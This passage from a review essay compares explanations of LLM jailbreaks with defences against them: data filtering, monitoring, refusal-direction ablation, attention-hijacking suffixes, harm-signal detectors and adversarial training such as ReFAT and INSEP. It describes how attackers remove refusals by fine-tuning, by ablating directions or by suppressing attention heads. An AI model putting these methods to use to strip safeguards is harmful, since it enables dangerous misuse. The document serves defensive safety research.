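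They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge possible answers one at a time, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

More strikingly, the filtered models resisted attackers who can edit a model's weights. Fine-tuning can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of relevant biology text. This is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, and it matters most for open-weight models.

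O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run it could run it for longer. They suggest good training data may be the real obstacle, since the biology test material they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. How much data an attacker would need for dangerous material is unknown.

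The filter also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information, since the filtered models answered well when given a relevant passage. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The team argues that an attacker who can search for the information gains little from having a model repeat it. This is convincing for simple facts, but less so for a highly capable model that could combine scattered sources into a plan, a case the team could not test with its small models.

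Filtering seems to work better against some harms than others. Two other groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, removed toxic and other harmful text from training data in 2025, and some of their models became easier to attack. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise facts that appear in only a few documents. If they are right, filtering should work better for pathogens than for hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

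Within its limits, filtering comes closer to a guarantee than a classifier does, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. Yet its builders needed even less knowledge of jailbreaks than Anthropic did. They needed a list of dangerous subjects and enough computing power to train a model from scratch. Filtering also keeps the removed knowledge from legitimate biologists, unless the developer gives them separate access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models consult restricted databases.

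### Watching accounts instead of messages

The defences described so far judge a text or change a model. A developer can also look for suspicious behaviour across many requests and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards include controls on who gets access and offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they take place. It gives no figures for how often these two catch an attacker.

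Monitoring could work without any understanding of the jailbreak. The 2026 production classifier blocks about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. If those blocks were spread evenly across users, someone who made 200 requests would expect 0.1 blocks, and fewer than one such account in 5,000 would have three. An account with dozens of blocks would therefore stand out, regardless of what its messages contained.

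A toxicologist, however, will trigger many more blocks than a novelist, and a wide safety margin widens this gap. When Fable 5 blocked nearly every biology question, repeated blocks were weak evidence of bad intentions. Safeguards that catch more jailbreaks can therefore make blocks less useful for identifying malicious users. Developers can reduce this conflict by verifying who their users are, and Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk security work until it can better restrict it to known good actors.

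Monitoring is also weak against an attacker who arrives with a finished jailbreak. Someone who developed it elsewhere, or spread the search over many accounts, may trigger few or no blocks. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, closing the account afterwards is too late. Peng and colleagues likewise say that rapid response works best when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges and each failure of the defence does little damage.

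### Do the repairs ever end?

Defenders of the first premise can reply that each repair blocks the jailbreaks people have found, but attackers then find others, and without an explanation the developer has no reason to expect this to stop. Peng and colleagues support this view, noting that attackers publicly broke one of the strongest defences of its time within hours of its release. They also cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's verdict that a decade of work and thousands of papers on a similar problem in image recognition had produced "limited progress". In Communications of the ACM, Aman Priyanshu of Cisco describes a continuing "rat race" between attackers and defenders.

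Anthropic largely accepts the premise of this reply. It thinks making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and it aims to find the serious jailbreaks before criminals do. It compares jailbreaks to software vulnerabilities, which also never run out, but concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

Endless repair matters more the longer each gap stays open and the more an attacker can do in that time. Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak 30 days after each repair, and the developer takes three days to notice and fix it. The system is then vulnerable for three days in every 33, or about 9 percent of the time. That may be tolerable if an attack takes weeks of work with the model, but an attacker who needs only one conversation can wait for the next gap. Repairs can also make gaps rarer if each one forces attackers to spend longer on the next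 jailbreak, as AISI's timings suggest they sometimes do.

The reply is therefore strongest for harms that an attacker could cause with a few answers, where deterrence is not enough and none of these defences comes close to the guarantee needed. But the lack of an explanation may not be why they fall short. Knowing why jailbreaks work would end the repairs only if developers could remove the cause while keeping the model useful.

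## Explanations of jailbreaks and what each side gained from them

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several explanations of why jailbreaks work, and most have tested theirs by using it to design new attacks or to strengthen a model. A few did both with the same finding, which makes it possible to compare how much attackers and defenders gained.

### Gaps left by safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first, which they called competing objectives, is the conflict between a model's training to refuse and its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

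The team used both ideas to design new jailbreaks and tested them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with black-box access. On 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing, the best new jailbreak for each model succeeded 94 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 84 percent against Claude. The top jailbreak from a popular sharing website succeeded 75 percent of the time against GPT-4 and never against Claude. The new jailbreaks did about as well on 317 other requests that the team had not seen when designing the jailbreaks.

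They also tested the explanation by altering two of the jailbreaks in ways that should remove the conflict between objectives. The success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 percent for one and from 25 percent to zero for the other. The test used only 32 requests, so the drops amount to five and eight answers. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle whether it is right.

This work gave defenders advice but no tool. Training a model against one family of attacks left it open to others. Claude v1.3 resisted almost all the role-play jailbreaks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but for each of the 32 requests at least one other jailbreak worked. Larger models would not solve the problem by themselves either. GPT-4 understood and answered some encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, so its greater ability created a new weakness. Wei and colleagues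 concluded that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a simple filter cannot recognise a request that only the model can read. Anthropic's later probe, which reads the model's own activations, meets this condition with little extra computation.

This is the best evidence that an explanation can help ordinary attackers, who need only a chat window to use it. How much it helped is less clear. Versions of several of these jailbreaks were already circulating online, so other people had found them without the theory. The team also did not compare its results with those of equally skilled attackers who lacked the theory. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses mismatched generalization to explain why a model that resists several techniques separately can fail when an attacker combines them.

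A more specific explanation concerns the part of a reply that safety training affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mostly changes the first few tokens. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer to a request can be split into two factors:

> P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first token)

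Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then refuses in ordinary use, but if something makes the reply begin differently, little prevents the model from continuing it. The usual training data encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so the model rarely sees a reply that starts to comply and then refuses.

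Two experiments support this account. In the first, the team gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B that had received no safety training. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests and Gemma to 85.4 percent. When the researchers began each reply with a short refusal phrase, the figures dropped to 2.1 and 1.0 percent, so a few words reduced harmful answers almost as much as safety training does. In the second, the team compared the token-by-token predictions of models with and without safety training on a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply at the start of an answer and much less later on.

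Qi and colleagues used the explanation to design a remedy. They fine-tuned the already safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply complies for up to 100 harmful tokens and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the first 5 to 40 tokens of the reply | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
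| A program optimises text added to the request (two test sets) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Attacker varies the settings for sampling replies (two test sets) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

Judges liked the model's answers only slightly less after the change, preferring them to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. The improvement was weakest against optimised text, which still jailbroke the model almost one time in five.

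Attackers gained almost nothing from this explanation, which came after all three types of attack were public and attackers had learned by experiment that the opening of a reply matters. Defenders learned from it what to train.

It also explains why fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, with the largest changes in the first few tokens of its answers. Qi and colleagues therefore tried a training rule that keeps the model's predictions for those tokens close to the original model's. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time with this rule and 88.9 percent without it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could impose such a rule, but no one can impose it on a person who has downloaded the weights.

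Developers can also deepen safety training by changing its schedule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule that, on three models, suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard preference optimisation. The suppression was still 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

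### The refusal direction

Other researchers looked for refusal inside the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded a model's activations while it read harmful requests and again while it read harmless ones. They averaged each set and subtracted:

> r = mean activations on harmful requests − mean activations on harmless requests

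The result, r, is the refusal direction. Each average is a list of thousands of numbers, so r is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a request's activations can point along it to varying degrees. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, so the direction is a cause of refusal as well as a sign of it. The finding made it easy for attackers to remove refusal from open-weight models.

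Defenders can measure how far a request's activations point along the direction and treat a high value as a warning, or they can push the activations further along it to make refusals more likely. They can also build the direction into training, which the next section covers.

Steering a model toward refusal also makes it refuse more harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. The directions differ, and those for safety and content policy resemble one another more than they resemble those for requests that are too vague or that the model can't carry out. Yet steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between fewer harmful answers and more over-refusal. A developer who strengthens one kind of refusal therefore strengthens the others too.

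The same research casts doubt on whether a single direction is enough, because other components of refusal remained after the researchers removed one. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions, each able to control refusal, and argued that a full account must include nonlinear effects. A monitor that tracks only one direction could therefore miss a jailbreak that works through another.

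Attackers appear to have gained more than defenders from the original finding, at least at first. But it mostly just made attacks more convenient, since anyone able to change a model's activations could already fine-tune the model, and a few training steps could undo its refusals. Customers of a closed model cannot change its activations, and they can fine-tune it only if the company offers that option.

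### One mechanism used for attack and defence

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It studies jailbreaks in which a program finds a string of seemingly meaningless text to add to a request, and examines why some of these strings work on many requests and others on only a handful.

The team generated 1,200 strings for Google's small Gemma2-2B model and combined them with 741 harmful requests, producing nearly 900,000 prompts. They scored each string by its universality, the share of requests on which it worked. Most strings worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the best worked on 20 to 60 percent. For comparison, they also generated 100 strings each for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

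The explanation involves a few formatting tokens that come between the user's text and the reply. Attention, the part of a model that moves information from one token to another, carries information from the user's text to these tokens just before the model starts writing. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of that information came from each piece of text:

> dominance of a piece of text = (c · y) / (y · y)

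Here, y is everything attention delivers to the last token before the reply, and c is the part that comes from a given piece of text. The dominance scores of all the pieces add to 1. The jailbreak strings scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including jailbreaks written by people. In some layers, the strings supplied almost all of y and the harmful request supplied almost none, an effect the team calls hijacking.

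To test whether hijacking causes the jailbreak, researchers took 1,000 successful prompts and blocked the flow of information from the jailbreak string to the formatting tokens. Almost all the jailbreaks then failed. Hijacking also helps explain why some strings are more universal than others. Across 350 strings, its strength at one layer had a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 with universality, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

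The team then used the finding for both attack and defence. With white-box access, they used the strength of hijacking to guide the search for new strings, which made the strings more general without extra computation. For defence, they found the strongest 1 percent of the contributions flowing from the user's text to the formatting tokens, and cut each to a tenth of its size. This requires neither training nor knowing whether a prompt contains a jailbreak.

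| Model | Average universality of new strings | Success of 1,500 test jailbreaks under the defence | Loss in answer quality | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% → 20.9% | 60.0% → 9.3% | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% → 38.6% | 60.0% → 16.3% | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% → 9.5% | 60.0% → 23.7% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

Attackers got strings that were 1.1 to 4.5 times as general, which the paper rounds up to five. Defenders cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4. The defence gained more on Gemma and Qwen, and the attack gained more on Llama, though this comparison is rough because the two factors measure different things.

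But these numbers measure different things. The attack figure is an average over newly made strings, each built from a single request, and most of those strings are weak. The defence figure comes from a fixed set of prompts that the team chose so that about 60 percent would succeed. A low starting rate also makes a large multiple easier to reach. Llama's increase to 4.5 times its original rate is about 7 percentage points, less than Gemma's increase of nearly 10.

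The team tested the improved defence only on ordinary strings, but developers need to know how well it works against the improved attack. If the two effects multiplied, attacks on Gemma and Qwen would succeed about 0.3 times as often as before, and attacks on Llama about 1.8 times as often. There is no strong reason to expect them to multiply. The improved strings rely more heavily on the contributions that the defence suppresses, so the defence might weaken them more than it weakens ordinary strings, or they might be strong enough to work despite it.

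The defence is also narrow. Hand-written jailbreaks, such as role-play scripts, hijack the formatting tokens less, so there is little reason to expect that suppressing hijacking would stop them. All three models are small by current standards, and the main analysis covers only one of them.

### Requests that the model registers as harmful

A jailbroken model might fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. The difference matters to defenders because in the second case the model's activations still contain a signal of harm that defenders can read. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many jailbreaks fall into the second case.

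*Minionese* also summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The harm signal appears while the model reads the instruction, and the refusal signal appears just after the instruction. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the harm signal in place.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the point at which role-play breaks the link between the two. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both in the same role-play script. The difference between the model's activations on the two requests shows how strongly it distinguishes harm. The team compared this difference, δ, with the corresponding difference without the script, r:

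> strength of the remaining signal ≈ (δ · r) / (r · r)

The value ranges from near 1, when the script leaves the signal intact, to near 0, when little of the signal remains. In three model families, the signal stayed strong over the words of the request but weakened at the tokens that mark the start of the reply, where refusal would normally begin.

Chowdhury and colleagues then restored the difference that the script had removed, and refusals returned. This gives defenders a specific place to intervene. Attackers learn less from it, mainly that parts of a role-play script that do little separately can matter in combination, which people who write such scripts could discover themselves.

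Yin and colleagues traced a similar split to attention heads, the small units that make up a model's attention. They needed pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, and about 10,000 attempts produced only 176 for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. In each model, about 20 heads that normally respond to harmful requests responded only weakly under a jailbreak, most of them in the earliest layers. A similar number, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbroken request than to the plain one.

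For attackers who have a model's weights, this identified a very small target. Suppressing eight of the early heads made the two models answer 95 and 82 percent of requests they had previously refused. Suppressing about 20 randomly chosen heads made them answer an average of only 4 and 10 percent.

Yin's team built a detector for defenders that adds up the strongest harm signals and flags a request if the total passes a threshold. It needs no training beyond choosing which activations to read. They tested it on ten collections of harmful and harmless requests, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The detector averaged 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, the best dedicated safety classifier they tested. On six other models, it scored between 0.752 and 0.860.

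On one collection of adversarial requests, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 as a detector of harm, while the detector reading the same model's activations scored 0.976. The activations therefore distinguished nearly all the harmful requests, even though the model answered many of them.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the harm signal also grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is hard to detect at the words of the reply but clear at the marker that opens the model's turn, so the proposed defence inserts this marker partway through a reply and reads the activations there. Qi's team found that safety training may affect only the first few tokens of a reply, but the harm signal persists well beyond them.

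Like attackers' gains, these detectors should be judged by what the explanation adds to what people could already do. Anthropic's production probe also reads activations, and its builders needed no such explanation. Yin's detector performs roughly as well as trained classifiers. But the explanation gives a reason to expect such detectors to work on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which success on known ones does not provide. That reason is weaker against attackers who know about the detector and design their jailbreaks to suppress the harm signal too.

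Yin and colleagues list the need for internal activations as a limitation. This requirement limits outsiders who want to protect someone else's model, but a developer running its own model already has those activations.

### Do jailbreaks share a cause?

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, one explanation could support a general defence. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts made by applying 35 types of attack to 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models and trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed.

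The probes were at least 70 percent accurate on every model, and more than 80 percent accurate on three, when tested on attack types included in their training. The team then left out one of the ten most successful types at a time, trained the probes on the remaining types and tested them on the missing one. Average accuracy fell to between 41 and 79 percent, depending on the model and the kind of probe, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The highest averages all came from Ministral-8B, which had received no specific safety training.

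Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a model, though they concede that a common feature might exist that their probes are too simple to find. Even so, the result counts against any single explanation, including the ones above. A developer who waited for a full explanation before acting might need a separate one for each family of attacks, including families not yet invented.

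The detectors that read harm signals worked on several kinds of jailbreak, which is consistent with this finding because they measure something different. Kirch's probes predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, which depends on the trick it uses. Yin's detector identifies whether the underlying request is harmful, and a request for a weapon is still a request for a weapon whichever trick is used. A defender can therefore look for harm without knowing which jailbreak the attacker has used or why it works. This favours the approach behind the classifiers in the previous section.

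In a second paired test, Kirch and colleagues used their best probe to alter the models' activations as the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. They limited the changes so that scores on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same. Without changes, the models complied with 21.0 percent of the requests on average. Changes towards a successful jailbreak raised compliance to 41.0 percent, and changes in the opposite direction lowered it to 4.8 percent. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same data lowered it only to 11.8 percent.

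Both results come from the same probe and the same set of requests, so they are easier to compare than those of Ben-Tov and colleagues. Compliance roughly doubled in one direction and fell by more than three-quarters in the other. The attack did worse than the best existing jailbreak for each model, which averaged 49.4 percent. Attackers therefore gained less from knowledge of the model's internals than they could already get from published jailbreaks.

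This balance depends on the model. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) studied only Gemma-7B. On that model, the attack raised compliance from 17 to 74 percent, beating 34 of the 35 jailbreak types, while the defence lowered it to 6 percent. An attacker who chose the right model could gain a great deal from the same kind of probe.

### What attackers need in order to use an explanation

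Explanations can also save attackers time. In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) report that knowing the internals of small open-weight models cut the time to find a jailbreak from hours to minutes or less. This is the clearest support for the weaker form of the second premise, that an explanation makes attacks easier.

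Most of the offensive gains in this section require white-box access, and people with that access have the least need for jailbreaks. The developer of a closed model can use the same findings to protect it, while its customers cannot see the activations. Attackers could still develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and use it on a closed one. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not measure that kind of transfer, because their universality score counts the requests a jailbreak works on rather than the models.

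The exception is Wei and colleagues' explanation, which is also the least technical. It refers only to how developers train models, and anyone can use it by typing a prompt. So far, the deeper explanations have been harder for outside attackers to use.

| Explanation | Gain for defenders | Gain for attackers | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalization | Design advice, with no measured improvement | New jailbreaks with up to 94% success on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3 | Black-box |
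| Safety training affects mainly the first few tokens | Success falls from 42–57% to 3–5% when the attacker controls the start of the reply | None measured, since the attacks were already public | Control over the reply's opening or settings, or white-box |
| Refusal direction | A signal to monitor or strengthen, at the price of over-refusal | Refusal becomes easy to remove | White-box |
| Hijacking of the formatting tokens | Success falls from 60% to 9–24% | Strings become 1.1 to 4.5 times as general | White-box |
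| Harm signal persists during a jailbreak | A detector that needs no training and roughly matches dedicated classifiers | Suppressing eight components makes models answer 82–95% of refused requests | White-box |
| Different jailbreaks use different features | Compliance falls from 21% to 5% | Compliance rises from 21% to 41% | White-box |

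## Training a defence on attacks

Anthropic trained its classifiers partly on jailbreaks that people had already collected. In adversarial training, the developer goes further by attacking its own model, training it to resist the attacks that succeeded, and then attacking the new version. The developer has to keep producing attacks rather than rely on a fixed collection, because each update changes which attacks work. If preventing jailbreaks requires knowledge that would also help people build them, that should be evident in adversarial training.

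### The objective and one round of training

Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve this problem:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ in T(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x is a request, and y is the response the developer wants, such as a refusal. The attacker makes a change δ to the request, chosen from the set of permitted changes T(x), such as adding up to ten tokens at the end. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to respond with y, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum finds the most damaging permitted change to each request, and the outer minimum finds the weights that keep the loss low after that change.

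The set T(x) plays the same role as the attacker class A in the definition of a guarantee. Nobody can compute the inner maximum for text, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 ways to add ten of them. The developer instead runs a search and trains on the worst case it finds, so the model only learns to resist attacks that search can find.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this method on models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. In each round, they attacked the current model and added 200 new attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, drawn from this pool and from unaltered ones, favouring recent attacks and those with the highest loss. They searched longer for attacks in later rounds, because the model had become too hard to attack with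 the original search.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98, for a loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. The search finds an altered version that the model refuses with probability 0.05, which raises the loss to 3.0. The update then changes the weights so that the model refuses the altered version more often, perhaps with probability 0.6, for a loss of 0.5. Harmless examples in the same training set keep the model from learning to refuse everything. In the next round, the search may find a different alteration that raises the loss more under the new weights.

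The method worked well against the attacks used in training. On several tasks, it cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent in five rounds, and to below 5 percent with further rounds. Howe's team trained the models on attacks that add text at the end of the input. The larger models also resisted text inserted shortly before the end, but no model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning. A developer therefore needs to know what kinds of changes attackers will try, though not why those changes work.

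The quality of the search for attacks also matters. When the team trained small models on randomly chosen additions, the success rate of a much stronger attack fell only from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and large models gained even less protection. Developers who rely on adversarial training therefore have a reason to invent better attacks.

The jailbreaks left over from training target a version of the model that no longer exists, but some could still work on other models. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) optimised attack text on one open-weight model and tried it on another, Qwen3-8B, where it succeeded on 15 percent of harmful requests. A developer can delete these leftover jailbreaks. The search program is more useful to an attacker because it can produce new jailbreaks for any model it can access.

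### Attacking the activations instead of the text

Searching for attack text is slow because text changes in whole tokens. A program can use a gradient to guess which token to replace, but it still has to try many candidates. Activations are numbers that a program can adjust by any amount, so it can follow the gradient directly.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes advantage of this. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, give its objective in a form close to this:

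> min over θ of the sum of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with the size of δ at most ε

The model's early layers, f, turn the request x into activations. The attacker adds δ, now a list of numbers, to those activations, and the later layers, g, produce the response. The limit ε stops the attacker from replacing the activations altogether. A related method, embedding-space training, makes the same kind of change to the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes them.

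Neither method requires anyone to write a jailbreak. A jailbreak can influence the reply only through the activations that the later layers receive. If training has covered the change that a jailbreak makes to those activations, the model should resist it, even if nobody has written that jailbreak yet. The developer does need harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. Some versions also require examples of harmful answers, which a model without safety training can write.

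The drawback is that the permitted changes to the activations don't exactly match the changes that text can cause. No text could produce some of them, so part of the training teaches the model to resist impossible attacks. A real jailbreak may also change the activations by more than ε.

### The refusal direction as a simulated attack

Latent adversarial training still has to search for the worst change to each request's activations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with an explanation of how models refuse, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found.

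The team first checked whether jailbreaks act on the refusal direction. They attacked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with four kinds of jailbreak: text found by gradient search, text produced by a genetic algorithm, requests rewritten by a second language model, and scripts written by people. In all three models, successful jailbreaks of every kind shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction. When the team restored the lost refusal signal, the success rates fell sharply.

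A trainer can therefore imitate a jailbreak by removing the signal. Yu's method, ReFAT, does this about half the time it trains the model on harmful requests, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The training data contain no jailbreaks. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the program recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Embedding-space training | ReFAT | Refusal direction removed: original → ReFAT |
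|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.6% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 53.3% → 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.9% | 41.6% | 27.0% | 18.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 34.8% | 26.5% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

The four middle columns give attack success rates averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak. ReFAT did better than the alternatives on every model. It also made refusal much harder to remove by altering the model's internals (last column).

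ReFAT also needs little compute. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass through the model, which computes its output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. ReFAT takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. Latent adversarial training and embedding-space training, which search activations, each take 11 of both, while R2D2, which searches for attack text, takes 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. Yu and colleagues say ReFAT needs 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, but that ratio is right only for forward passes. If both kinds of pass count equally, R2D2 takes about 1,030 times as much compute as ReFAT, and the methods that search activations take about nine times as much.

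The models lost little of their usefulness. Their scores on a general-knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point. Mistral-7B answered 88.4 percent of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4 percent, but this rate fell by the same amount after ordinary refusal training, so the simulated attack probably did not cause the drop.

Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible change to the activations. Their evidence is weak because they compared it with 99 random changes of the same size, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, most random changes do very little. They also found that some jailbreaks still beat the hardened Llama by getting it to use another language or slang, probably because the team had computed the refusal direction from standard English.

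*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also finds that jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction and argues that removing this direction during training makes a large collection of jailbreaks unnecessary.

A later evaluation was much less favourable. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained eight open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ReFAT. They then attacked the models with four methods that edit the weights to remove refusal and one that controls the start of the reply. Their overall score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises harmful answers, incoherent or evasive ones, over-refusal and lost knowledge. ReFAT averaged 0.391, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models, and scored lower than the undefended version on five of the eight models. It also made Qwen2.5-7B more vulnerable to the attack that controls the start of the reply, raising the average harm score from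 0.101 to 0.528.

These results do not refute Yu's. The evaluation included no jailbreaks that work through the user's text, ReFAT's main target, and it used default settings that Yu's team had chosen for other models. Brugere's team, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, was also promoting a rival defence. But anyone applying ReFAT to a new open-weight model will probably need to retune and retest it.

Attack success alone can be a misleading measure of a defence. In the same evaluation, latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3.2-1B's harm score to 0.003, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests.

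### When a defence sharpens the target

Training against attacks changes how a model represents harm, which may help someone who can inspect the model's internals. Abbas and colleagues looked for such an effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat by comparing the ordinary model with two other versions, one given embedding-space training and one given latent adversarial training at its fourth layer.

The team measured how each model's activations differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and how widely these differences were spread across separate directions. In the latent-trained model, two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation, compared with 54 percent in the ordinary model and 49 percent in the embedding-trained one. The team had expected latent adversarial training to scatter the refusal signal, but the training concentrated it.

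They then removed a refusal direction from each model and counted how often it still refused 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Direction computed from the model itself | Direction from the ordinary model | Direction from the latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

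When the researchers used each model's own direction, the latent-trained model did worst, at 16.9 percent. The difference between it and the ordinary model is too small to be sure of, because their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 20.1 percent for the latent-trained model and 16.9 to 23.9 percent for the ordinary one). The embedding-trained model clearly did better than both.

When the same direction was removed from each model, the latent-trained model refused most often, whether the direction came from that model or the ordinary one. Latent adversarial training seems to have made the model slightly more resistant while giving attackers a better direction to remove. Removing that direction also worked on the other models, roughly halving the ordinary model's refusals. An attacker with the hardened version could therefore use its direction against the unhardened one.

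A plausible reason is that latent adversarial training only prepares the model for changes up to a certain size. The model can withstand these by making the difference between its representations of harmful and harmless requests too large and consistent for them to reverse. But removing the direction deletes the part of the difference that lies along it, however large, and a consistent difference is easier to estimate from a few examples. The same consistency can help defenders, since it should also make the difference easier to detect with a monitor that reads activations.

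These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and tests on other models found the opposite. In Yu's tests, removing the refusal direction succeeded 45.0 percent of the time on a latent-trained Llama-3-8B, compared with 53.3 percent on the original. On Qwen2.5-7B, Brugere and colleagues found that latent adversarial training lowered the harm score under a similar attack from 0.801 to 0.608. The two teams measured harm differently, and Yu's used a variant of latent adversarial training that targets particular harmful answers. The Llama 2 result shows that a defence can expose the mechanism it strengthens, but not how often this happens.

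Developers may be able to avoid the problem by spreading the refusal signal over more directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a study of a model with 1 billion parameters, linked the signal's concentration to training examples that all begin in much the same way. Training on refusals with more varied openings spread the signal out and made it harder to remove. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

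Brugere's own defence, INSEP, deliberately blurs the signal. At each step, an automated adversary picks the harmful and harmless requests that the model separates most clearly. INSEP then adjusts the model so that the two groups overlap along the refusal direction, while training it to keep giving the same refusals and helpful answers. INSEP averaged 0.799 in the team's evaluation, well ahead of every other method. However, the attacks mostly computed the direction from requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data, and the team did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. Blurring the signal may also make it harder for a developer's own monitors to read.

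### How the costs grow against each other

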